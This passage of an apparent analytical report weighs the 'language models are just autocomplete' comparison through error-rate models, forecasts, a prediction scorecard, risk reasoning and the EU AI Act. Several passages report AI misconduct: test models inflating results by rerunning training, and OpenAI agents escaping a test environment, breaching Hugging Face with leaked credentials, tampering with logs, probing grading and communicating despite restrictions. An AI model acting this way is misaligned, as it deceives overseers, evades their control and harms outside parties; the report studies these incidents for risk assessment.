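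| "The average of the internet" | The first training learns which continuations are likely | The whole distribution and the samples a product draws from it |
| "They just memorise" | Models compress their training data and sometimes repeat it word for word | Memory in the weights, in the current text and in outside storage |
| "It remembers everything about me", "it remembers nothing" | The weights stay fixed in use, but a product may store conversations | The same three kinds of memory |
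| "Post-training is a removable filter" | Some products do have separate filters | Changes to the weights and filters outside them |
| "They think like humans", "they understand nothing" | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Competence at tasks and agency |

The entry for what the filter slogan gets right comes from Lin's discussion, because the original table has the correction in that place.

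The word-pair predictor shows what is wrong with calling a language model "the average of the internet". After "the", it gives "cat" a probability of 1/3 and "mat" 1/6. Three products can use the same table of counts and still write "mat" there at different rates. One that always picks one of the most likely words will never write it. One that squares the probabilities and rescales them, a common way of making output more cautious, will write it 10% of the time, and one that uses them unchanged will write it 17% of the time. A chatbot's bland writing may therefore come from a setting, and an assessor can check this by changing the setting.

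Lin also applies the table to academic publishers' rules. The Association for Psychological Science warns authors that language models can generate content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". The warning is often correct, but its wording suggests that a system trained on language must be bad at science. Lin would rather ask which prompts and tools produced the text and how someone checked it against primary sources.

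Lin writes that language models are next-token predictors "at the mechanistic level", but none of the paper's distinctions separates a network's training objective from the mechanism it learned to meet that objective. An assessor needs that distinction as well. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Jacopin's small models all produce their rhymes one token at a time, but Claude sometimes has the rhyming word ready before it begins the line, and the small models apparently don't.

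## Turning the comparison into predictions and scoring them

After a speaker has explained which part of a language model they are comparing to autocomplete, an assessor still has to decide how far to trust the comparison. The fourth step is to write down what the model could not do if the comparison held, and then check whether the model does it. The word-pair table cannot produce "the dog saw the cat", so if that sentence appeared, some other kind of program must have written it.

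"It's just autocomplete" isn't a testable prediction until the speaker adds a task, the conditions under which the model will attempt it, a date, and a result that would count against the claim. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review, quotes a prediction that lacks most of these. In 2022 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would "never approximate human intelligence". Many leading models now also learn from images and through reinforcement learning, so they don't test a claim about language alone. The prediction also doesn't specify how close a system must come to "approximate" a human. But LeCun has also made a much more precise argument that an assessor can score.

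### One error in a hundred

LeCun set out the argument in a social media thread in 2023, which the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. Let *e* be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. LeCun accepted that training can make *e* smaller. But halving *e* only doubles the length of the answers a model can produce at a given success rate, so LeCun concluded that developers would have to give up *autoregressive* models, which generate each token based on the ones before it. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that LeCun was still calling such models "doomed" at a seminar in September 2025.

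Miranda (2026) writes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that "the algebra is fine". The argument's doubtful assumptions are that errors are independent of one another and that the model can never recover from one. LeCun himself volunteered in a 2024 interview that independence is "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

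### What changes when a model can repair its errors

The assumption that errors are permanent matters more. Suppose that at each token a correct text goes wrong with probability *e*, and a text that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability *r*. The probability that the text is correct after *n* tokens is then

*r*/(*e* + *r*) + *e*/(*e* + *r*) × (1 − *e* − *r*)ⁿ

If *r* = 0, this is LeCun's formula. If *r* is larger, the probability levels off at *r*/(*e* + *r*) instead of falling to zero. In the table, *e* is 0.01 throughout.

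| Chance of repair at each token | Correct after 100 tokens | Correct after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 39% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 91% |

Even a model that is ten times less likely to repair an error than to make one does about 2,000 times better over 1,000 tokens than a model that never repairs errors.

Commenters on a forum post, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, argued about whether models can recover from their own mistakes. One pointed out that a model writing out its reasoning sometimes notices a wrong answer and corrects it, so the chance of error can go down as the text gets longer. A defender of LeCun replied that a model trained on human writing has little practice with its own mistakes. In a chess commentary, for example, it might write that the queen has been captured when it hasn't, and then continue as if that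 were true. The defender thought a model would need a huge collection of its own mistakes with corrections to learn to recover, and that such a collection was unlikely ever to exist.

That was a reasonable worry about base models. The defender added, though, that the problem came from learning purely by imitation, not from writing one token at a time. Reinforcement learning removes that restriction because the model practises on text it has written itself, mistakes included, and earns a high score only if the final answer is right. So the argument may hold for a base model but fail for a post-trained one with the same architecture.

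### Are all tokens equally risky?

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that every token carries the same risk of error. They divide tokens into a few that depend on distant context, such as a factual claim or a change of topic, and a majority that grammar and the preceding words largely determine. If only 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carry a 1% risk and the rest carry almost none, the answer is correct 61% of the time.

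If the *average* risk is still 1% and all of it falls on those 50 tokens, each has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the chance of getting all 50 right is about 0.001%, which is worse than before. Concentrating the risk helps with long texts only if the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suspect that it does, but they describe their model as a synthesis of other people's findings and have not fitted it to data.

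Errors can also depend on each other in a way that makes failure more likely than LeCun's formula predicts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a case where each mistake in the text slightly raises the chance of the next. If the first step fails one time in 1,000 and the risk grows by 1% with each step, the 200th step fails about seven times in 1,000. This model isn't fitted to data either.

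The best evidence in LeCun's favour is *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026). Raju and Netrapalli studied long, repetitive tasks with one right answer, such as arithmetic, and proposed that small errors in the attention mechanism build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula, which has two adjustable numbers for each model and prompt, closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on many tasks, though not all. So errors do accumulate predictably on some tasks, but the researchers also found that better prompts reduce them, and they don't regard these errors as a sign that reasoning has collapsed.

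### Twenty-seven hours

If errors accumulated as LeCun feared, models should fail at long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this with a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results from November. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, mostly software tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025.

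Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens during a 27-hour task. LeCun's formula gives a 50% success rate only if *e* is about 3.5 in a million. Either models now make errors that rarely, or they repair many of the errors they make. We can't tell which from the time horizon, but either explanation contradicts the claim that autoregressive models are doomed.

The formula can still roughly describe how success declines as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that METR's earlier results more or less fit a constant risk of failure per minute of human work. If so, a model that completes 27-hour tasks half the time would complete 54-hour tasks a quarter of the time, and would reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about nine hours. A buyer who needs reliability should take this seriously. But the pattern doesn't put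 a fixed limit on the length of tasks AI can complete, because the risk per minute has kept falling.

To test the formula, someone has to measure a model's error rate, *e*, on short tasks and use it to predict how the same model will do on long ones before seeing the results. A user who picks a new *e* after every result can make the formula fit anything.

The 27-hour figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. A model that made an irreparable error every hundred tokens would have a horizon far shorter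 than even 12 hours.

### Ten to the power of 35

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks, Collin Burns and colleagues made an influential forecast about AI's mathematical ability in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. The dataset contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The researchers trained several sizes of GPT-2 on mathematics. The smallest, with about 0.1 billion weights, solved 5.4% of the test problems, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, solved 6.9%.

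Ten times as many weights, or parameters, therefore added about 1.3 percentage points. At that rate, going from 6.9% to 40% takes 26 more tenfold increases, which gives the paper's figure of roughly 10³⁵ weights. No one could build a model that large. The researchers concluded that larger models alone would not be enough and that the field would probably need new algorithms.

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers, then commissioned forecasters to predict the best score by the end of June 2022. As Steinhardt reports in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), they expected 12.7%. The best score was actually 50.3%, from Minerva, a Google model with 540 billion weights. The forecasters had not expected a score that high until 2025.

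*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), by Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues, gives enough detail to show where Minerva's extra points came from. They built Minerva from PaLM, a general language model of the same size.

| System | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| The 2021 trend, extended to 540 billion weights | about 10% |
| PaLM | 8.8% |
| PaLM with further training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages (Minerva) | 33.6% |
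| Minerva, taking the most common answer from many attempts | 50.3% |

The trend was about right about the effect of size alone, which helped about as little as the 2021 paper implied. The comparison with GPT-2 is rough, because PaLM saw a few worked examples in its prompt and had no training on the problems. PaLM scored 41.5 points below the final score. Training on different text added 24.8 of those points, and using the model differently added the other 16.7. So about 60% of the difference comes from the assumption that people would go on training models as before, and about 40% from the assumption that they would go on using them as before.

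Minerva and PaLM wrote out their working before answering. Hendrycks and colleagues had tried this in 2021 and found it made their small models slightly worse. The test was fair, but its result didn't hold for larger models with better training.

It would be unfair to score the 2021 paper as a plain miss, because its claim was conditional on the trend continuing and it named new methods as the way to do better. The forecasters made an unconditional prediction and were wrong. Anyone who took "10³⁵ parameters" to mean that language models could not do mathematics also made an unconditional prediction and was wrong.

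### A bear and a sum

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller offered a more direct test in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to imitate their messages without ever seeing what the words refer to. One islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks for advice, saying she has only some sticks. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not help, because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are. They gave GPT-2 the bear message and the unfinished sum "Three plus five equals", and published its continuations, which were poor.

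GPT-3 passed the tests within the year. OpenAI had announced it a few weeks before the paper appeared at a conference in July 2020. When the writer Gwern Branwen tried the same prompts on GPT-3, it gave sensible advice about the bear and could do the sum. GPT-3 was a base model that had learned only from text, so post-training can't explain the difference.

Bender and Koller could answer that their thesis was about meaning and that the prompts only illustrated it. That defence is consistent, but if a system without meaning can pass every test that a system with meaning would pass, assessors cannot use the thesis to predict what the system will do.

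### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude, and said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). To show how quickly expectations had shifted, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalled that someone at dinner the evening before had asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. Aaronson meant the title to mock the 2021 phrase "stochastic parrots", and added a note explaining this after readers complained that it belittled the models.

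The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At ten tokens a line, that is 174 million tokens. With LeCun's 1% error rate and no corrections, the probability of getting them all right would be about 1 in 10^760,000. But Lean rejects invalid steps, and the model can then try again. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what models can do when something catches their errors, but much weaker evidence of how often they make them.

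The achievement is somewhat smaller than the proof's length suggests. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge let the proof grow partly because he finds big numbers funny, and bet that most of it was unnecessary. But every line is valid, and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

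This result counts against any version of the autocomplete comparison that implies a language model can't help find a correct proof of something nobody had proved. It doesn't refute narrower versions. Claude is a post-trained model, and it had a proof checker and guidance from a professional mathematician, so the result is little evidence of what a base model could do alone.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede question the achievement on other grounds. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof has traditionally been something mathematicians can grasp, discuss and check for themselves. Such proofs also pass on ideas that others can use. Nobody can yet do much of this with a proof that is 17 million lines of code. Many mathematicians share the concern. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician prominent in the Lean community, as saying "we don't even know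 why the theorem is true", and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas.

De Toffoli and Duede seem right that the proof has given people little understanding so far. Mathematicians want understanding from a proof, but the autocomplete comparison is about what the model can produce. A prediction that no language model would prove the hypothesis would still be wrong, even if the proof is unreadable.

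### Where the older picture did well

Some predictions based on the autocomplete picture also came true. The clearest is that a system trained to produce likely text will produce it whether or not it knows the facts. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, looks at the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm put the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. At that rate, for every 40 questions Astra failed to answer correctly, it would have answered about 24 wrongly and declined the other 16.

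The same figures count against the stronger claim that language models *must* behave this way. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All three are language models, so the rate must depend heavily on something else. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues suggested a cause: most tests give no marks for "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores teach their models to guess.

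Another successful prediction is that models would be good at some problems and surprisingly bad at similar ones. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review gives an example from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, since small kiwis still count. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant remarks like this one. A system that relies on how word problems usually go might well subtract the 5, because a number in a word problem is usually there for a reason. Newer models may no longer make this mistake. Mitchell argues more broadly that a person's skill at one task is often a guide to their skill at similar ones, and that this doesn't hold for AI models.

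The autocomplete picture also implies that models will recombine known ideas and struggle to find good new ones. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new post-training technique, each using up to 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The models had to match a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol's method, apparently copied from methods it already knew, produced 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for the method's slowness. Fable's produced no improvement.

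Both models also reported inflated results, which they got by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human technique in their training data and still didn't match it. This suggests that part of the difficulty was carrying out an idea, which the autocomplete picture doesn't specifically predict. Epoch AI also tested only one technique, so the result supports the sceptics only slightly.

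Other recent tests support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

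A model worked through an unsolved problem in mathematics, yet models couldn't design a useful test. Whether a model can find out that it is wrong explains this difference better than whether the task is new or familiar. Lean rejects a bad step in a proof at once, while a bad research idea may look fine for weeks. Quick checks like Lean's can also supply the scores for reinforcement learning. That would make *r*, the chance of repair, high in mathematics and programming and low in work that depends on judgment.

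### When the new system was less new than people thought

People who reject the comparison with older systems make predictions too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years have now passed. Deena Mousa reports in *The algorithm will see you now* (2025) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025.

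An older system would have been a better guide. American clinics had been using software to mark suspicious spots on mammograms since the late 1990s, and in 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues found that it had not made diagnoses more accurate. Neural networks read images much better than that software did, but they faced some of the same obstacles. Good results in a test didn't guarantee good results in a clinic, and radiologists do a lot besides reading images. Hinton's prediction about jobs depended on those obstacles disappearing too.

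In his 2024 interview, LeCun also overestimated how different new systems would be. He predicted that many systems would soon be able to plan an answer before giving it, and that their design would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive language models. OpenAI released o1, which could plan in this way, within months, but so far o1 and most later reasoning models still write one token after another. LeCun had objected that a language model uses the same amount of computation for every token, though he noted that a longer answer gets more computation in total, which is how a chain of thought helps.

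### The scorecard

| Made in | Prediction | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Neural networks will outdo radiologists in five to ten years, so hospitals should stop training them (Hinton) | Record number of US training posts in 2025 | Miss |
| 2020 | A system that learns only from text can't advise on a bear attack (Bender and Koller) | GPT-3 did so that year | Miss on behaviour, no score on meaning |
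| 2021 | If trends continue, 40% on MATH needs 10³⁵ parameters (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 50.3% in 2022, after changes in training and use | Condition not met |
| 2021 | The best MATH score in mid-2022 will be 12.7% (Steinhardt's forecasters) | 50.3% | Miss |
| 2021 | Fluent text will mislead readers because no knowledge need lie behind it (the "stochastic parrots" paper) | Models guess on 4% to 59% of the questions they can't answer | Hit, but to very different degrees |
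| 2022 | Training on language alone will never approximate human intelligence (LeCun and Browning) | Leading models no longer fit the description | Can't be scored |
| 2023 | Accumulating errors doom autoregressive models (LeCun) | Horizons of up to 27 hours, though errors do build up on repetitive tasks | Miss on the conclusion |
| 2024 | Systems that plan their answers will have a very different design (LeCun) | Reasoning models plan in writing, one token at a time | Half hit, half miss so far |

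Several entries in the last column are qualified because the original prediction left something open. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a forecast specific enough for anyone to score. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of METR's longest time horizon at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours, a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours, and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote that the forecast already seemed much too low.

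The November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original median. But METR had replaced part of its task set with harder tasks by then, so the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. A good forecast also has to specify which version of the test it refers to.

### Revising the prediction afterwards

People often spoil a scorecard by changing the prediction once they know the result. Someone predicts that a language model can't do arithmetic. When it can, they say they meant that it can't do arithmetic *with understanding*. The new claim may be true, but it is a different claim and needs its own dated entry. Enthusiasts do the same when a deadline passes. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The software industry as a whole was nowhere near that in September, and reaching 90% later would not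 make the original forecast correct.

An objection raised after a result may rest on a standard that people already held. Mathematicians were already complaining about proofs they couldn't follow in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. De Toffoli and Duede's essay raises a similar objection, but the magazine that published it made the standard sound like a reaction to the result by introducing it as a "radical new definition" of proof. To check whether a standard was made up to dismiss a result, an assessor can look for written evidence that people held it beforehand.

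### Picking only the famous misses

People also distort the record by choosing which predictions to score. Critics of LeCun like to quote his 2022 remark that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots could soon answer that question, and the remark became famous because it failed so quickly. Sceptics like to quote Hinton's prediction about radiologists. If a person makes 20 predictions and 15 come true, a list of only the five that failed makes them look as if they are always wrong. Most of the eight predictions in the scorecard are also famous, so they are not a sound basis for calculating how often sceptics or enthusiasts are right.

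The remedy is to choose the source before looking at the results, and then to score everything in it that can be checked. LeCun's 2024 interview scores better by this method than his critics' opinion of him would suggest. He was wrong that long answers would drift into nonsense. So far he has also been wrong about the design of planning systems, though he was right that they would arrive within a few years. He said that unusual prompts would continue to break models' training, and Mitchell still lists manipulative prompts among models' weaknesses. He also said that generating many answers and selecting the best one was possible but extremely wasteful. Minerva had already gained 16.7 points on MATH in much this way, but it had to solve every problem many times.

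## Risk assessments that treat language models as text tools

Most of the wrong forecasts in that scorecard did little more than embarrass the forecasters. The autocomplete comparison can do more damage when someone uses it to decide that a harm is too unlikely to test for or regulate. The fifth step is to identify which conclusions depend on the comparison, so that the assessor knows which ones to reconsider if part of it turns out to be wrong.

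People who think language models are safe because they are text tools usually reason like this:

1. A language model learned by predicting the next word.
2. So predicting words is all it does.
3. So it has no aims.
4. So it can't plan.
5. So it can do harm only through the text that people read, or through people who misuse it.
6. So it is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe that nobody intended.

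Few people write out the steps between this argument's first claim and its last. Without those steps, a reader can't tell which evidence would count against the argument.

### A chatbot declares its love

In *Profound confusion vexes AI 'doomers'*, the mathematician and economist Edesess (2026) argues that people who fear extinction from AI attribute "insidious agency" to a program. Edesess discusses Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told the reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Microsoft could not explain why. Roose had asked about "dark desires", and Edesess says the chatbot had learned from romance novels what sort of words follow such a question, so it did "precisely what it was designed to do".

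The explanation is plausible and is a good reason not to infer that the chatbot was in love. Edesess is also right that one strange conversation is poor evidence that AI will wipe out humanity.

But "designed to do" can refer to the training objective, which rewarded likely text, or to Microsoft's goal, which was a product that helps people search the web. A declaration of love can be likely text and still be a failure of the product. Researchers call a system *misaligned* when it acts against its developer's intentions, so Edesess has explained how a case of misalignment came about rather than shown that there wasn't one.

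The argument that a language model has no aims because it only predicts text is also weaker than it looks. A model trained on thousands of crime stories can predict what a criminal would do next. In a chat window the prediction is only a story, but if another program carries out each predicted step on a real computer network, the result is a break-in, whether or not the model wants to steal anything. For a risk assessment, whether a system has desires matters less than whether it keeps working towards a result when something blocks its way, which testers can observe.

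### Models with access to other applications

Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, writes in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that the "one and only thing" language models do is predict what the user expects to hear. Scherer calls fears of mass job losses "just as speculative as fears of AI-induced extinction". Scherer answers the objection that newer systems act as agents by saying that agents are simply language models that developers have linked together or given access to other applications. Scherer adds that agents often amplify errors instead of correcting them.

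That is a fair description of many agents, but access to other applications is what lets a model do harm without anyone reading its text, for example by deleting a file or sending a payment. If agents do amplify errors, assessors should lower their estimates of what agents can achieve and raise their estimates of how often agents cause accidents. Scherer agrees that such systems can be harmful where accuracy matters, but treats this as a reason to keep them out of policymaking and to doubt that they will replace workers.

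Scherer also cites evidence about jobs that doesn't depend on how language models work. AI had produced no measurable gain in productivity across the economy, and a 2025 study found that programmers were 19% slower with AI, although they believed it had sped them up. An assessor has to judge this evidence separately, and it becomes outdated quickly. The programmers used tools from early 2025, when METR's time horizon was about an hour.

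Scherer's main worry is a financial crash. The eight most valuable American companies make up nearly 40% of the S&P 500 share index, and all of them have invested heavily in AI. Large technology companies expect to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and they are borrowing a growing share of it. Scherer argues that even if AI transforms the economy, a crash is likely if the change takes longer than lenders expect. This conclusion could be right even if everything Scherer writes about word prediction is wrong.

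### Which claim does each finding affect?

The evidence against the autocomplete comparison comes from several kinds of research, and each finding affects a different part of the argument.

| Claim | Evidence against it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words is all a model does | A network trained to give the answers to sums learned a method for adding, and Othello-GPT kept a record of the board | Which methods a particular model has learned |
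| It has no aims | Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour gets results | Whether a model pursues anything beyond its current task |
| It can't plan | Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared rhymes in advance, and models complete tasks that take people up to 27 hours | How long a plan a model can keep to, and whether small models plan at all |
| It can do harm only through text or misuse | OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test | How much harm such agents could do against better defences |
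| A catastrophe is very unlikely | None of these findings directly | Nearly everything |

The last row does not support a high estimate, because refuting the earlier claims only removes one reason for a low one.

The most direct evidence about harm is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) describes how AI agents in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI got out of their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part and that they were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions on doing so.

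The agents' attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence against the claim that harm can come only from a model's text or from misuse, because nobody was harmed by reading what the agents wrote and no user told them to attack. It is weaker evidence about their aims. OpenAI had put them in a hacking test, and looking for the test's grading scheme doesn't show that they wanted anything after it ended.

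In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) objects to phrases such as "rogue agency" in reports of the incident. He or she describes a language model as a "probabilistic text-prediction engine" and argues that human-like metaphors misdirect public concern. The objection is reasonable because "rogue" suggests a motive that nobody has established. But Sinha also says plainly that the agents bypassed internal barriers, used leaked credentials to reach Hugging Face's production servers and tampered with logs. Assessors still have to explain how that happened and what would prevent it, even if they avoid every metaphor.

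### How certain does the argument have to be?

Someone can find every step of the argument convincing and still have no right to a very low estimate. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of the four inferences that lead from "it learned by predicting" to "harm only through text or misuse", given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

which leaves a 19% chance that at least one fails. Suppose also that the risk of an unintended catastrophe is zero if the argument holds and 5% if it doesn't. The overall risk is then 0.19 × 5%, or about 0.9%.

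The numbers are invented, and an assessor with other grounds for optimism could replace the 5% with something much smaller. But the calculation shows that being fairly confident in the autocomplete argument isn't enough to justify an estimate of one in a million. An assessor relying on that argument alone would have to be almost certain of every inference in it, and there is already strong evidence against several of them.

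### Where the parrot comparison directs concern

The autocomplete comparison also draws attention to some risks. Besides the concerns described earlier, the 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" warned that extremists could fill message boards with generated text to make their views look popular, and that people could extract personal details from a model's training data.

Several of these harms are worse because the model doesn't understand what it writes, so someone who accepts the comparison should be more worried about them. But the harms to readers and to people named in the training data all happen through text. Focusing on text made sense in 2021, when most language models only processed text. An assessor using the same list today will examine misinformation closely but may never consider what a model could do with a password.

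Kempt and Lavie suggest that the image of language models as parrots has itself become a risk. People who know little about the models might underestimate them and so be more vulnerable to the harms of using them. The image might also "dampen the demand for regulation", since few people see a need to regulate something they think of as a parrot.

They offer this as a possibility, without data. The experiments by Hou and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, described at the start of this report, give it little support, though neither team tested the parrot image itself. Many people who use such images also want action against technology companies. Scherer, for example, urges policymakers to keep calling out the harms the industry causes. The comparison may therefore affect which rules people ask for more than whether they want any.

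### What academic publishers tell authors

Lin found that academic publishers' AI policies, as of 1 April 2026, described language models in the same way. The publisher SAGE warns that a model trained on data up to a certain year may have incorrect or incomplete knowledge. That is true of a model that answers only from its training data, but many products search the web before they answer. The American Psychological Association says that the organisation running an AI system will likely have access to whatever an author enters. Lin replies that this depends on where the product stores the information and who can see it.

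SAGE also warns that a model may reproduce passages from existing sources without citing them. Lin thinks the more common failure is borrowing an argument or a method in new words. An editor who thinks of the model as a store of text will run a plagiarism check and miss the borrowing.

SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science also state that language models cannot "replicate human creative and critical thinking". This claim is sweeping and unnecessary in instructions for authors. Lin agrees with the policies' emphasis on disclosing AI use, checking citations and protecting confidential material, and all three requirements make sense whether or not a model can think creatively.

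The comparison seems to have done limited damage here, mostly by leading editors to focus on the wrong kind of copying. The policies may have had little effect anyway. In one analysis that Lin cites, about 70% of journals had an AI policy, but authors rarely disclosed AI use, and the rate of AI-assisted writing did not differ detectably between journals with a policy and those without.

Some judges made a similar mistake after lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* submitted citations that an AI system had invented. The judges ordered lawyers to disclose any "AI use". Lin points out that the danger was fabricated sources, which an order can address directly.

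### The AI Act and its intended purposes

The European Union's AI Act is a more consequential case. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and modelled it on product safety law, in which a manufacturer states what a product is for and shows that it is safe for that use. The proposal defined a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider specified in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

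A system's intended purpose largely determined which rules applied. The Commission proposed to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. It listed eight high-risk areas, including hiring, education and policing, in which providers would have to manage risks, document their systems and make human oversight possible. Providers of a chatbot intended for anything else would have to do little more than make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine. A separate rule on labelling deepfakes covered images, audio and video, but not text.

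Judging risk by stated purpose works well for a program that sorts job applications, because the program can do little else. A general-purpose model has no single purpose. GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced the year before, could draft an advertisement or comment on a job applicant, depending on the prompt. If its provider named no high-risk use, the proposal required almost nothing of that provider. If another company built a hiring tool on the model, that company would be responsible for the quality of training data it had not chosen and usually could not inspect. Harms that belong to no particular use, such as help with cyberattacks, had no obvious place in the scheme.

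Lawmakers noticed the gap a year before ChatGPT appeared but did not at first agree to fill it. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the council of member states' governments, proposed stating that the Act would not cover a general-purpose system merely because it was on the market. In December 2022 the governments instead proposed applying an adapted version of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that others might use in high-risk areas. In June 2023 the European Parliament asked for separate duties for developers of the underlying models.

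The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 still sorts AI systems by purpose, but it adds a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which it defines by the wide range of tasks they can perform competently. Developers must document these models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for openly released models. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The risks mentioned in the Act's preamble go beyond harmful text and include cyberattacks, tool use, models that copy themselves and problems of control.

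The duties that lawmakers added for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026. A code of practice explains how to comply, including when a developer may rely on the assessment of a similar model. The high-risk duties at the centre of the 2021 proposal were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

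### A mistaken comparison or ordinary lawmaking?

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, see the Act as an example of an "analogy trap", in which lawmakers fit AI into familiar categories such as products, infrastructure or platforms. They grant that reasoning by analogy is a normal and often successful way for institutions to learn. But they object that the Act classifies systems by context of use rather than by capability, so scrutiny tends to come after developers have settled what a system can do. This is a fair criticism of the 2021 scheme, but the chapter on general-purpose models does classify by capability.

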